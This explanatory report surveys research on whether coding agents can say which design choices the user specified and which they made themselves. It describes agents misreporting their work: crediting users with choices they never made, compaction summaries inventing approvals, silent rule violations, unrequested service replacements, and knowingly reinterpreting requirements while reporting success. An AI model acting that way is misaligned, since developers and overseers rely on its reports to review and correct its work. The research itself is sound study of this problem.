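# Whether coding agents can report which design choices were theirs and which were specified

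## What counts as specified and what counts as the agent's own choice

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task over many steps, reading and editing files and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. The user types a request, often only a sentence or two, and the agent changes and tests the code until the task seems complete. Along the way it follows some instructions and settles many questions that the request left open, such as where to put a new function, what to call it, which library to import and how to handle bad input. Each of these is a design choice, a point on which a competent programmer could reasonably have written the code differently.

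A session produces two texts, a transcript and a work report. The transcript is the record of user messages, agent messages, tool calls and their results. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code saves all of these to a plain text file on the user's machine. The work report is the agent's own account of what it did, usually its final message or the description of a pull request (a set of changes that colleagues review before merging). In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) define a report as the agent's complete account of its work at a particular point in a conversation, and they check whether its claims about actions and results are accurate. The attribution report is the part of the work report that identifies where each design choice came from. An agent can describe every change correctly and still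 give the reader the wrong idea about who decided on it.

Developers depend on such accounts because most of them do not watch the agent work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely monitored an agent in real time. They reviewed the work afterwards and took shortcuts. Several treated the plan they had agreed with the agent as a reliable guide to what it then did, and some skimmed its summaries and explanations for anything odd. "I don't care what it does in between," one of them said. However, one developer working inside a larger system read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the interviewers, and they mostly delegated small tasks, which the researchers suspect is one reason they saw little need to watch. Longer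 tasks would give them more reason to watch, but watching would also take more time. Yang and colleagues describe developers who hand off a task and come back to a report, and later agent sessions that rely on the same records to resume the work.

### Four origins

Suppose a user of a Python web shop writes: "Add CSV export to the orders page at /orders/export. Use pandas." CSV is a plain-text table format, and pandas is a Python library for handling tables. The agent first proposes streaming the file, which means sending rows to the browser in batches so that the server never holds the whole file in memory. The user replies, "Yes, do that." The agent then notices that the project keeps each page's code in its own file in the `routes` folder, so it adds the new route to `routes/orders.py`. It writes two functions, `export_orders` and `rows_to_csv`, and puts the second in a new file, `csv_utils.py`.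 If there are no orders, its code returns a file with only the column headings.

| Design choice | What settled it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The route `/orders/export` | The request | Specified |
| The library, pandas | The request | Specified |
| Streaming rows in batches | The agent's plan and the user's yes | Accepted |
| Route code in `routes/orders.py` | The existing folder layout | Inherited |
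| A new file, `csv_utils.py` | Nothing before the agent wrote it | Agent's own |
| The names of the two functions | Nothing before the agent wrote them | Agent's own |
| Headings only when there are no orders | Nothing before the agent wrote it | Agent's own |

A specified choice is one the user stated in the request, a later message or a standing instruction file. Such a file, typically `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, sits in the project and holds conventions that the agent loads at the start of every session. A line the user added months ago still counts as specified, even if nobody mentions it. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed called this file his most important asset. Another had hardly touched the configuration, and nearly everything such a user specifies has to come from the conversation.

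An accepted choice is one the agent proposed and the user explicitly approved. Claude Code has a plan mode for this, in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing any source files. Some of the interviewed developers bargained at this stage, and one would ask the agent why it laid out the folders as it did. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* goes further:

 
this 2026 paper describes a programming assistant that puts decisions to the programmer on its own initiative and keeps them in an editable record linked to the code.

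Approval has to be explicit because agents now normally proceed without asking. According to Anthropic, sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. A user who saw no questions has therefore approved nothing. It also makes sense to separate choices the user accepted from those the user specified, since the agent proposed the accepted ones and the user may have agreed without much thought. *Atlas* (2026), which draws on interviews with researchers who use coding agents, describes one who took the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it laid out the options with reasons. Such acceptance counts as approval, but it is weaker evidence of what the user wanted than an instruction the user wrote unprompted.

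Inherited choices come from code that was already in the repository, so whether a choice counts as inherited depends on when somebody labels it. `csv_utils.py` is the agent's own choice this week, but next week another session will find it there and may add a second export function to it. By then the file is part of the existing layout, even though only the first agent ever decided on it.

The remaining choices, which nobody stated or approved and existing code did not settle, are the agent's own. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines a similar category, the "implicit assumption", by three conditions: the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it held, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt while producing meaningfully different code. Even a short program can contain several. In one of Wu's examples, a model asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a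 target wrote seven lines that returned positions instead of the numbers, assumed that only one pair existed, returned an empty list when there was none, and used more memory to run faster.

Wu's definition is too narrow here because Wu counts a difference as meaningful only if the program behaves differently on some input. That includes the headings-only file but excludes function names and file layout, which matter a good deal to whoever maintains the code. The definition is also too broad, because Wu compares the code with the prompt alone, so a convention copied from the repository or a plan approved in conversation would count as an assumption.

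Choices specified by the company that makes the tool, rather than by the user, fit none of the four origins well. Claude Code, for instance, adds its own instructions to the conversation. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a line crediting the agent as co-author of a commit (a saved set of changes), which may appear even though the user wrote no such rule.

### Asked for, or chosen anyway

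If the user's first message includes the sentence "Use pandas", the transcript shows that the user specified pandas. It doesn't show whether the agent would have used pandas without that sentence, because it records a single run with the sentence in place. To find out, one has to delete the sentence and rerun the agent, preferably several times because its output varies, or ask the agent to predict the result. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ask models such questions about their own transcripts and check the predictions against reruns.

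The sentence may have made little difference to the choice of pandas. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks whose descriptions did not name the libraries in the reference solutions. NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib were the three most used libraries for all eight. This is only loose evidence about the orders page, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the prompt told them to use an external library, whereas an agent writing a CSV export today could use Python's built-in `csv` module. Still, it shows that pandas can be both specified and what the agent would have picked anyway. The sentence may have mattered more for the route, since an agent might well have chosen `/orders.csv` or `/export/orders` without it.

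Suppose a user asks for pandas and the agent reports that it used pandas because the user asked. The report describes the request correctly but may be wrong about the cause. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, apply a causal standard, under which a model should credit a user's suggestion only if it would have answered differently without it. They test this by removing the suggestion and asking again. By that standard, an agent that would have used pandas anyway is wrong to credit the user. But omitting the request would be a mistake if the reader wants to learn what the user required.

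Most readers of work reports are in that second position. A colleague who wants to replace pandas with something lighter needs to know that the user asked for pandas, but doesn't need to know what the agent would have done in another run. The causal question is useful for other purposes, such as finding out whether a line in the instruction file has any effect.

A user can also influence a choice without requesting it. Suppose the user mentions in passing that the finance team opens these files in Excel, and the agent starts each file with a special marker that helps Excel display accented letters. Without the remark, the agent probably wouldn't have added the marker. It is still the agent's own choice, because the user never asked for the marker and may not know it exists.

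### Reading the record, and losing it

Sorting choices by origin is therefore mostly a matter of carefully reading the transcript, the standing instructions, the repository as it stood before the session and the finished code. A colleague or a second model with the same materials could do it too. Because the task doesn't require introspection, researchers can test whether agents can do it without first settling whether language models can introspect. The reading is harder in a long session where the user changes course halfway or answers a five-point plan with "looks good", and such cases need labelling rules.

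The agent, however, may no longer have the record. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session outgrows that window, the tool replaces older messages with something shorter, usually a summary, in a process called compaction. Anthropic warns that the summary keeps the user's requests but that "detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost". According to Anthropic's *Context window*, rules that load partway through a session because they belong to a particular folder or type of file are also lost in the summary. The agent can then see a convention in the code it wrote but have no record of the instruction behind it. An outside reader with the full transcript file is better placed to tell where the convention came from, unless the agent opens the file too.

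How much an agent loses when its session is compacted depends on the method. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, compared three ways of compacting sessions in Pi, an open-source coding agent. Pi's default has the model restate the user's messages in a summary. A popular extension keeps a shortened version of the first request, and their own method keeps every user message word for word. Only their method guarantees that an instruction stays in the agent's context in the user's own wording.

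Woolford and Suzuki's experiment used a single session and measured whether the agent stuck to its earlier plan, so it does not show how often agents get attribution wrong. But one agent, working from a default summary, wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim that the summary had introduced. Psychologists call this a source-monitoring error, in which someone remembers information but not where it came from. They also cite users' complaints that, after compaction, agents "mistake who said what".

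### Omission and false credit

An omission is a design choice that is in the code but not in the agent's report. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, give the example of a developer who asks for a login system. The agent imports bcrypt, a library for protecting passwords, and does not mention it in its reply. The developer may find out only through a security audit or a licence check. The researchers have registered a plan to measure how completely and accurately Claude Code and Codex disclose the libraries they add. Their June 2026 protocol contains no results yet, and it tests whether the agent mentions a library, not whether it reports who chose it. It is still the closest to a direct test, as no published study appears to score coding agents on how well they distinguish their own design choices from specified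 ones.

False credit to the user means reporting a choice as specified or approved when the user neither stated nor approved it. In the orders example, the agent might write, "As requested, an export with no orders returns the column headings only," although the user never requested this. A careful reviewer can catch an omission by comparing the report with the code, but cannot detect false credit that way, and a reviewer who believes the report has no reason to question the choice. Colleagues may then treat the headings-only file as a requirement.

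Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured something similar in the summaries that agents write for themselves at compaction, but tested permissions rather than design choices, using two small open models on synthetic tasks. False authorizations, which present an action as approved or allowed when the record contradicts this, appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. The true rates may be higher, since Chu's AI readers checked only the summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. The rate for design choices is hard to predict, because users rarely approve them as formally as the permissions in Chu's tasks. The way the errors arose is easier to apply to design. In Chu's development tasks, eight of the nine confirmed cases either extended an approval for deleting one record to other records or treated a pending request as approved. An agent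 could similarly extend the user's yes to streaming and report that the user approved the design of the export, including `csv_utils.py`.

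## Studies of what agents decide about structure, naming and dependencies when nobody says

A full attribution report on the orders page would need at least seven entries, even though the request was only two short sentences. Larger tasks leave more undecided, and several experiments from 2026 show how much by varying an agent's instructions and comparing the resulting code. None required the agent to say where its choices came from, so they show what an accurate report would have to contain, but not whether agents can write one.

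### Structure

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) write in *Architecture Without Architects* that coding agents now pick frameworks, databases and module boundaries within seconds, and that almost nobody reviews these picks as architectural decisions. They surveyed six tools and found five ways these decisions get made. Different models structure code differently, so selecting a model is itself an architectural choice. A tool may split a task among sub-agents, which then shapes the modules. Without a rules file, the agent defaults to patterns from its training data. Project templates come with a framework and database already chosen, and the tool's protocol for reaching outside services determines how the finished system connects to them. Template choices are hard to attribute, because the template's creator picked the database long before the session and the user may never have looked at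 it.

To illustrate the effect of prompt wording, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build three customer-service chatbots. A prompt for a bot that answers questions from a FAQ produced 141 lines of code in two files. A prompt that also required replies in a fixed, validated data format produced 472 lines in four files, and one that gave the bot three tools, such as account lookup, produced 827 lines in six.

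Much of the extra code is what the user requested, because the prompts specify different features. Konrad and colleagues nevertheless describe them as the same task in different words. Judging by the abbreviated prompts in the paper, the user asked for validation, but the agent chose to add retry logic and a fallback reply and to use Zod as the validation library. It also seems to have chosen the SQLite database in the version with tools, and Express, the web framework in all three versions. The researchers ran each prompt only once and offer the result as an illustration, not as proof.

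Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, kept the features fixed and removed only the architecture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a task-management service three times from a list of features, routes and data fields, then three more times from a prose description that also laid out seven components. That description required services to communicate through an event bus, a shared channel on which one component announces an event and others react to it, rather than call each other directly. An AI judge gave the requirements-only versions an average of 5.08 out of 10 and the versions with architecture guidance 8.42.

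That gap is weaker evidence about quality than it seems, because the largest differences were in the scores for following the architecture and its constraints, which the requirements-only agent had never seen. The average code quality scores were 7.33 and 9.00, and the judge was Sonnet 4.6 itself. The code the agent wrote without guidance is more informative. All three versions worked and covered every route, but the agent defaulted to simple request handlers around one shared data store and never built an event bus. A user who received one of these versions would therefore get a specific architecture that nobody had requested.

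Even a detailed specification leaves choices open. In Canedo's design, a new comment should notify the person assigned to the task, but the comment service may not query the task service to find out who that is. Agents working from the prose description intercepted events, had the router republish them, or silently broke the rule. An agent could describe any of these versions as "Implemented the event-driven architecture as specified", which would hide the decision a reviewer most needs to see.

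How much the agent decides also depends on the codebase. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, had Claude Opus 4.8 work through sixty change requests, each adding or revising a business rule on one endpoint (an address where a web service accepts requests). The agent did this in two versions of the same application, under four instruction conditions:

- the bare change request
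- the request plus a paragraph asking for well-structured code
- the request plus an automatic quality check, which triggered one rewrite if a change graded badly
- the request plus the formula for scoring the structure

Each combination had ten runs. The total complexity of the finished code varied little, but its placement varied a good deal in the Spring version. Spring is a Java framework in which a rule is a statement added to a method, and the framework doesn't fix where it goes. Under the bare request, 34% of all changes to the Spring version landed in a single file, compared with 12% when the prompt included the formula. The other version uses OfficeFloor, in which each rule becomes a new function in a declared chain. There, the single-file share was 11% under the bare request and barely changed under the other three conditions. Across eleven measures of placement, the instructions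 shifted the Spring code 2.7 to 10 times as much as the OfficeFloor code.

Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, compared only one codebase of each kind and selected the eleven measures. Across all 200 measures with a computable ratio, the median was only 1.38. The mechanism is plausible even if the size of the effect is uncertain. In the Spring version the agent must decide where to put each new rule, while in the OfficeFloor version the existing structure mostly determines where it goes. An accurate attribution report would therefore list more of the agent's own choices for the Spring code.

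A fifth condition added a second agent, which reviewed each change for structure before the coding agent revised it. This did affect the OfficeFloor code, raising the share of changes in one file from 11% to 15%. When the coding agent adopts a structure proposed by a reviewing agent, the user has still neither specified nor accepted it, but the phrase "changed after review" could easily suggest that they had.

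### When existing code settles the choice

Most sessions start in a repository that already has conventions. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely agents follow them, using two Claude models in Claude Code and two OpenAI models in Codex. In the main experiments, each agent added an endpoint to a small Python task-management service. The researchers looked at six design choices, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text. Each choice had two working options, and both passed the hidden tests. The study included 5,625 trials, counting follow-up runs in four open-source repositories.

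When the researchers removed all the earlier endpoints, all four agents had the same default for each of the six choices, and they kept to it in 359 of 360 runs. When six existing endpoints all used the opposite option, the agents followed the code instead, again in 359 of 360 runs. The prompt included an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code but didn't specify them, so the second result partly measures obedience to a general instruction.

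Zhu and colleagues also tested inconsistent repositories, which are common in practice. Three of the six endpoints dealt with tasks, which the agent was extending, and the other three with projects. The researchers changed some files in one group to the alternative option and left the other group alone.

| Files in the group using the alternative | Runs that adopted it, task files changed | Runs that adopted it, project files changed |
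|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 74 of 359 | 0 of 360 |
| 2 of 3 | 175 of 360 | 0 of 359 |
| 3 of 3 | 347 of 360 | 13 of 360 |

The agents copied the code closest to the task and almost never the code for projects. It also mattered which task file held the example: for one OpenAI model, moving two examples of text IDs to different task files changed the result from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15. In all 45 runs where the project files had a conflicting ID format, Claude Sonnet had those files in its context, and it explicitly discussed the conflict in 22 of them, so the agents hadn't simply overlooked the project files.

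"Inherited" is a clear label only where the existing code is consistent. When two of the three task files used the alternative, agents adopted it in about half of the runs. The repository contained two precedents, so picking one was partly the agent's own choice. A helpful attribution report would identify the file the agent copied and mention that others differ.

Zhu and colleagues then made the request conflict with the existing code. For two of the six choices and two of the agents, they wrote every existing endpoint to contradict a target option and varied what the prompt said about that option. When the prompt didn't mention the target, none of 60 runs used it. When a written rule stated the target and gave it precedence over existing code, 59 of 60 runs used it and passed the tests. When the prompt showed the target in a code example without saying that it took priority, only 38 of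 60 runs did both. Claude Sonnet went against the text-ID example in all 15 of its runs.

The written rule worked equally well in an instruction file and in the prompt, with 60 successes out of 60 for each. In the open-source repositories, such a rule raised the success rate from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120. But these rules were unusually explicit in stating that they outranked the existing code. Someone who writes "use string IDs" may not think to add that, and the experiment didn't test rules without it.

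When Sonnet returned a number despite the example, the user's preference was in the transcript but not in the code. The numeric ID is an inherited choice. If an agent noticed the example while writing its report and listed the ID format as specified, it would wrongly attribute to the user a format the user had tried to change.

### Instructions that agents do not follow

Standing instruction files can cause the same mistake on a larger scale. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from such files against commits that agents made while the instructions were in force. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. On average, they followed an instruction in 59.8% of relevant commits. This average was 63.6% for implementation details, 49.2% for testing and 38.2% for architecture. The architecture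 figure is based on only 40 instructions and did not differ significantly from those for the other categories.

These figures are rough, partly because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits. A language model also wrote the scripts that checked compliance, and only 71.3% of the 94 scripts the researchers inspected worked correctly. Some treated an example in the file as a literal requirement, which understates compliance. Others counted an instruction as followed whenever they found no evidence of a violation, which overstates it.

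The average is far below the 117 of 120 that Zhu and colleagues measured, but their study tested one clear rule about one choice. The files Voria and colleagues collected had a median length of 638 words. The agents in the Voria study were also probably older than those Zhu and colleagues tested, because its commits come from AIDev, a dataset researchers were already using in 2025.

An agent therefore can't compile its attribution report by marking every topic in the instruction file as specified. It has to compare each instruction with the finished code. If the file says that database queries belong in one folder and the agent put a query somewhere else, the report should attribute that location to the agent and mention the departure.

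Sometimes the instruction file and the code conflict before the session begins. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) examined 184 rules about which parts of a codebase may import which. They confirmed that 33 (18%) were broken on the day they were written, usually by older code, and nearly all of the 33 stayed broken. An agent in such a project sees one convention in its instructions and another in the files around it. Whichever it follows, the reader of its report needs to know that the two conflicted.

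Ghimire and Damian found new violations of these rules in only 0.29% of agent-assisted commits and 0.16% of other commits, and the total of 14 was too small to establish a difference. Compliance was much lower in Voria and colleagues' data, but the two results are compatible because a commit can satisfy a ban on certain imports just by having no reason to use them, whereas many other instructions require the agent to do something.

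### Libraries and names

The models that Twist and colleagues tested on short, self-contained tasks repeatedly chose the same few libraries, but agents working in real projects use a much wider range. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) counted 3,988 different external packages across 7,888 pull requests. Much of this variety may come from the projects themselves, since an agent that imports a package the project already uses is following an earlier choice. Newly added dependencies are more likely to be the agent's own choice, unless the user asked for them. Agents specified a version for 75.0% of the dependencies they added, and the version is another choice that a report can easily omit.

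Models may also replace choices that others have already made with their own. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that models favour particular cloud providers and replace services in existing code without the user explicitly asking for a change.

Users can also specify only part of a choice. In a test planned for *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, researchers will instruct agents to reuse an external library without saying which one, and record what they select. They will treat a preference as systematic if, at most decision points, one library accounts for more than half of the selections and the most selected library is the same in both tools and both programming languages. If an agent given this instruction adds bcrypt, the user specified the use of a library and the agent chose bcrypt,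 so a report that attributes the whole choice to either one would be misleading.

Few studies look at naming. The clearest evidence comes from experiments by Zhu and colleagues, in which two of the six choices were whether to name a response field `project_id` or `projectId` and whether to name a true-or-false value `completed` or `is_completed`. With no earlier endpoints to copy, all four agents chose `project_id` and `completed` in every run. When two of the three existing task files used the `is_` prefix, only one run in 60 used it, but when all three files did, every run used it.

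Both cases involve a convention with two obvious options. An agent that writes `rows_to_csv` or `csv_utils.py` is choosing from many more possible names, and these experiments don't show how often a second run would produce the same one.

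## Tests of whether models can list the decisions a request left open

An agent can't report where a choice came from if it didn't notice making it. An agent that does notice may still get the origin wrong. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *XYEval* that agents sometimes mistook a user's misleading suggestion for their own hypothesis. Several researchers have separately tested whether models notice these choices. Most of their tasks are single Python functions, much smaller than a coding agent's usual work. Nearly all the decisions they count concern what a program does, so the results provide little evidence about choices of names, files or dependencies.

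### Looking for choices in finished code

AssumptionMiner looks for what Wu calls implicit assumptions, choices the prompt leaves open that affect how the program behaves. It gives a model the original prompt and the generated code and tells it to audit the code as an expert software engineer. The model first lists every design decision the prompt doesn't require, with a realistic alternative to each. It then turns each one into a structured record with a category, a description, a reason, the alternatives, a confidence score and a severity rating.

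The six categories are input validation, data format, error policy, persistence (how the program stores data), performance and security. None covers naming, dependencies or file layout.

Wu's benchmark has 180 short tasks with ambiguous prompts and 676 annotated assumptions. The tasks include 150 from HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of Python exercises, and 30 new ones. The programs average 10.7 lines and 3.8 annotated assumptions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the reference annotations using the same extraction prompt. Wu and a second developer then checked whether each of the 111 annotations for the new tasks was valid, had the right category and pointed to the right lines of code. They removed two and changed the category of eight. Nobody checked the other 567, and Wu describes no search for assumptions that GPT-4o had missed. A model therefore gets no credit for spotting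 a choice that GPT-4o overlooked.

Wu scores the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed assumptions that match a reference) and recall (the share of reference assumptions that the model found). Under the lenient rule, an assumption matches if the task's reference list has an entry in the same category that hasn't already been matched. The best combination of open models scored 0.816 under this rule. Under the strict rule, the description must also name the same decision, and the score drops to 0.662.

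Wu's two-number program shows why the rules give different results. Its error-policy assumptions are that only one pair exists and that the function should return an empty list if there is none. Under the lenient rule, a model that listed only "errors are not logged" under error policy would match one of these assumptions, although it had identified neither.

The lenient score is almost uninformative. Four of the six categories each appear in 75% to 86% of the tasks, so a program that never read the code and always listed one assumption from each of those four would score about 0.82.

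The strict score is more useful for judging whether a model could write an attribution report. It implies that the combined models matched about 450 of the 676 reference assumptions, and that about a third of the 689 assumptions they listed matched nothing. Some of the unmatched ones may be real choices that GPT-4o left out of the reference list. The matching is also approximate. Wu compares descriptions using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and the cutoff agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs. GPT-4o scored 0.806, but it had also written the reference list. The open models date from 2024, so current agents may do considerably better.

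The models made mistakes that would matter in a work report. They missed choices that no wording in the code indicated, such as `users = {}`, which keeps user accounts in memory and loses them when the program stops. They also invented choices, such as a one-hour expiry for login tokens in code that set no expiry.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) plants the decision in advance so that it doesn't have to rely on a model's answer key. Each of the 40 tasks has a requirement that leaves one known point open and two reference implementations that settle that point differently. For example, one requirement asks for the volume of a sphere but doesn't say how to handle a negative radius. Given a radius of −2, one implementation raises an error and the other returns −33.51, but both give the same answer for 3.5. Claude Sonnet 5 drafted the tasks from MBPP exercises, and automatic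 checks confirmed that the two implementations disagreed on one chosen input and agreed on at least three others. Mitsui runs each test or example input on both implementations to find out whether its result depends on the decision.

Three models wrote a total of 600 test suites from the requirements, and 42.7% of the suites (31.0% to 49.5%, depending on the model) contained no test that could tell the two readings of those requirements apart. If an agent reports that all tests pass, the user may therefore learn nothing about which reading it chose.

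Reviewing the finished work did little better. Mitsui showed a model the requirement, tests and implementation for ten tasks and asked where the implementation might diverge from what the user intended. The model reviewed each task three times and named the planted decision in 4 of the 30 reviews. The wording of the question may partly explain the low figure. Wu asked for every decision in the code, whereas Mitsui asked for possible departures from intent, which gives a model little reason to mention a choice it considers reasonable.

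### Looking for them in the request

When Mitsui asked for a review of the requirement instead of the finished work, the model named the planted decision in all 30 reviews. However, the median review listed seven points, and only 17.3% of the points concerned that decision.

The main difficulty in designing an attribution report is that readers won't know about a decision it leaves out, but have to work out which point matters if it lists that decision among six others. These requirements each described only a single function. A similar list for a day's work by a coding agent could run to hundreds of entries, and developers who already skim their agents' summaries are unlikely to read it closely.

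Mitsui counted only the planted decision, though, so the 17.3% doesn't measure accuracy. Some of the other points may be real choices that a maintainer would want to know about, while others may be technically open but have only one sensible answer. An attribution report has to separate these, and the benchmark doesn't test whether models can.

A list based on the request alone also shows only what the agent could have decided, not what it did. In an early trial on 30 tasks, Wu had a model write the questions it would have asked before coding and treated them as a list of assumptions. This scored 0.37 on the lenient measure, compared with 0.59 for the full extraction prompt, because the questions were hypothetical and often didn't match choices in the code. Larger requests may make listing the open decisions even harder. Mitsui cites ClarifyCodeBench, a set of 419 tasks with about 690 ambiguous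 points, where models became much worse at asking about these points as their density increased.

Mitsui's own method shortens the list by running code. The model names an open point, writes two throwaway implementations meant to differ only on that point, and proposes an input. If both implementations give the same result, the method rejects the input and the model tries again. If the results differ, a person can choose between them. Mitsui calls the record of the open point, the input and the chosen result a decision pin.

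The extra step helps because models can name a point without finding an input that shows it. Asked whether a function may reorder the list it receives, for example, a model may propose finding the smallest number in `[3, 1, 2]`, which returns 1 whether or not the list is reordered. In tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, listing points and example inputs separated the reference implementations on 31 of 40 tasks for one model and 36 for the other. With the throwaway implementations, both reached 37. After Mitsui excluded inputs that had separated the reference implementations for the wrong reason or were otherwise unusable, the totals fell to 34 and 36.

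Even then, only 37% to 40% of the points that passed this check concerned the planted decision. The method also can't detect choices that leave behaviour unchanged. For example, two versions of the orders page produce identical output if they differ only in whether `rows_to_csv` has its own file, so the check would discard that point.

A pin can also show which reading an existing program follows. Across 703 programs that models had written independently, pins agreed with the benchmark's own test input on 96% to 97%. The disagreements came from three tasks. In one of them, four programs had no code for negative numbers and crashed. The pin classified this as a decision to raise an error, so behavior that a pin classifies as a choice may be an accident.

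### Running the request again

Several tools that ask users clarifying questions also look for open decisions, by running the same request several times and comparing the programs. They assume that if a request has two plausible readings, some runs will follow each. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, and found that it often fails.

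Their main test used ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of 378 MBPP tasks. These rewritten versions came from an earlier study that Papadakis co-wrote. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same output on every test input in the benchmark.

| Programs per task | Tasks where every program behaved the same |
|---|---|
| 5 | 79.1% to 89.7% |
| 10 | 50.3% to 73.0% |
| 25 | 23.8% to 61.6% |

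The ranges cover the three models and the three kinds of rewriting. Underspecified requests produced more varied programs on average, with inconsistency rising by a factor of 2.79, but on many tasks the model consistently used one interpretation. One original MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number, whole or decimal, while the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number.

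More runs help, but the number needed rises quickly as the second reading gets rarer. If a second reading appears in a fraction *ε* of runs, the chance that *k* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Ten runs would miss a reading that appears one time in ten about 35% of the time. A 95% chance of catching a reading that appears one time in a hundred requires about 300 runs. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of doing this for all 378 MBPP exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at more than $391.

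They also simulated a tool that asks the user a question only when the sampled programs disagree. Depending on the benchmark, 11% to 49.7% of underspecified tasks ended with a wrong program and no question. When the tool did ask a question, it could be about the wrong thing. For example, if two programs are based on the same misreading of the request but handle an empty list differently, the tool will ask about empty lists.

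The models may still have been aware of the other readings. Richter and Papadakis point out that a model may consider several and always write the same one, and Mitsui's reviews of requirements suggest that models can often name an alternative when asked. The coding agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments kept to their defaults just as consistently, but a default is still the agent's own choice if nobody specified it.

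Comparing different models may reveal more. Mitsui cites *Orchid*, a study in which two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, and two programs from different models did so on 57%.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had some success with repeated runs by comparing logical formulas instead of programs. Their system, VeriMed, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times. A solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of formulas, then looked for a machine state that one translation allowed and another ruled out. It found one for 12 requirements. Two of these set different air-detection limits for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed on how to treat a flow of exactly 200.

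Mitsui takes this as a sign that disagreement may appear in logic even when it doesn't show in code, but the figures are less contradictory than that suggests. The five translations agreed for 52 of the 64 requirements (81%), which is within the range that Richter and Papadakis found for five programs. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because researchers had deliberately made every MBPP task underspecified, while nobody knows how many of the dialysis requirements have two readings.

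The solver may have an advantage because it considers every possible flow rate, whereas tests reveal a difference between two programs that differ only at 200 only if a test uses that value. Some of the 12 disagreements may also come from the translation. The model had to express everything with 85 fixed variables, and several disagreements seem to have been about whether "bypass" also meant disconnecting the dialyzer, which had its own variable. The detailed counts may also be unreliable, because one table lists 14 distinct translations of a requirement that the model was supposed to translate only five times.

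After finding a disagreement, VeriMed has the model rewrite the requirement until the translations agree, which worked for all 12. In a requirement about how a pump delivers a drug, the model replaced "at the set rate or set volume" with "at exactly the set rate", dropping the set volume. VeriMed shows the user the new wording for review, but if the user misses the change, a later reader will think the user specified what the model chose.

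### Choices hidden behind a stated requirement

Agents also make decisions about requirements that the user did state. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied cases where an agent considers a design that meets a requirement but settles on one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. In one task, a method had to repair failed fields and preserve the ones that already worked. The agent planned to merge in all the new data, which could overwrite the working fields. It called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable" in its reasoning. If it then reported that the method worked as specified, the reader would not learn that the agent had reinterpreted the requirement.

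Wang and Zhang interrupt the agent just before it writes code and ask which requirements it has concluded could be handled differently. They present the message as coming from the people who wrote the task and might revise it, so the agent can report a choice as advice without admitting a mistake. The agent then checks each choice against the task description and finishes the work. GPT-5.6-Luna reported 90 such choices in 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 227 in 105.

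With this procedure, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 49.6% of the tasks. When Wang and Zhang asked the same thing without the advisory role, it solved 43.4%, the same as with no question. The difference is only seven tasks in one run of each version, and the success rate is an indirect measure of what the agent noticed. Still, the result fits the low figure for Mitsui's reviews of finished work. An agent may know about a choice but leave it out because it doesn't see the choice as a problem.

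When a rule is vague, the agent must also decide what it covers. Mitsui gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 twelve rules. One required an error for invalid input, and another required a function to preserve the type of number it receives, so `octagonal_number(3.5)` should return 29.75. With all twelve rules in the prompt, both models wrote a function that rejected 3.5 because it wasn't a whole number. Without the invalid-input rule, both models' functions returned 29.75.

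Mitsui then asked each model which existing rules conflicted with the one about preserving types. Neither model named the invalid-input rule in any of five attempts. The test covered only one pair of rules, so it doesn't show how often models miss such conflicts. But an agent that had written this function could truthfully report that the user wanted errors for invalid input without revealing that the agent had decided 3.5 was invalid, against the user's other rule.

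## Experiments on whether models know where information came from and what it changed

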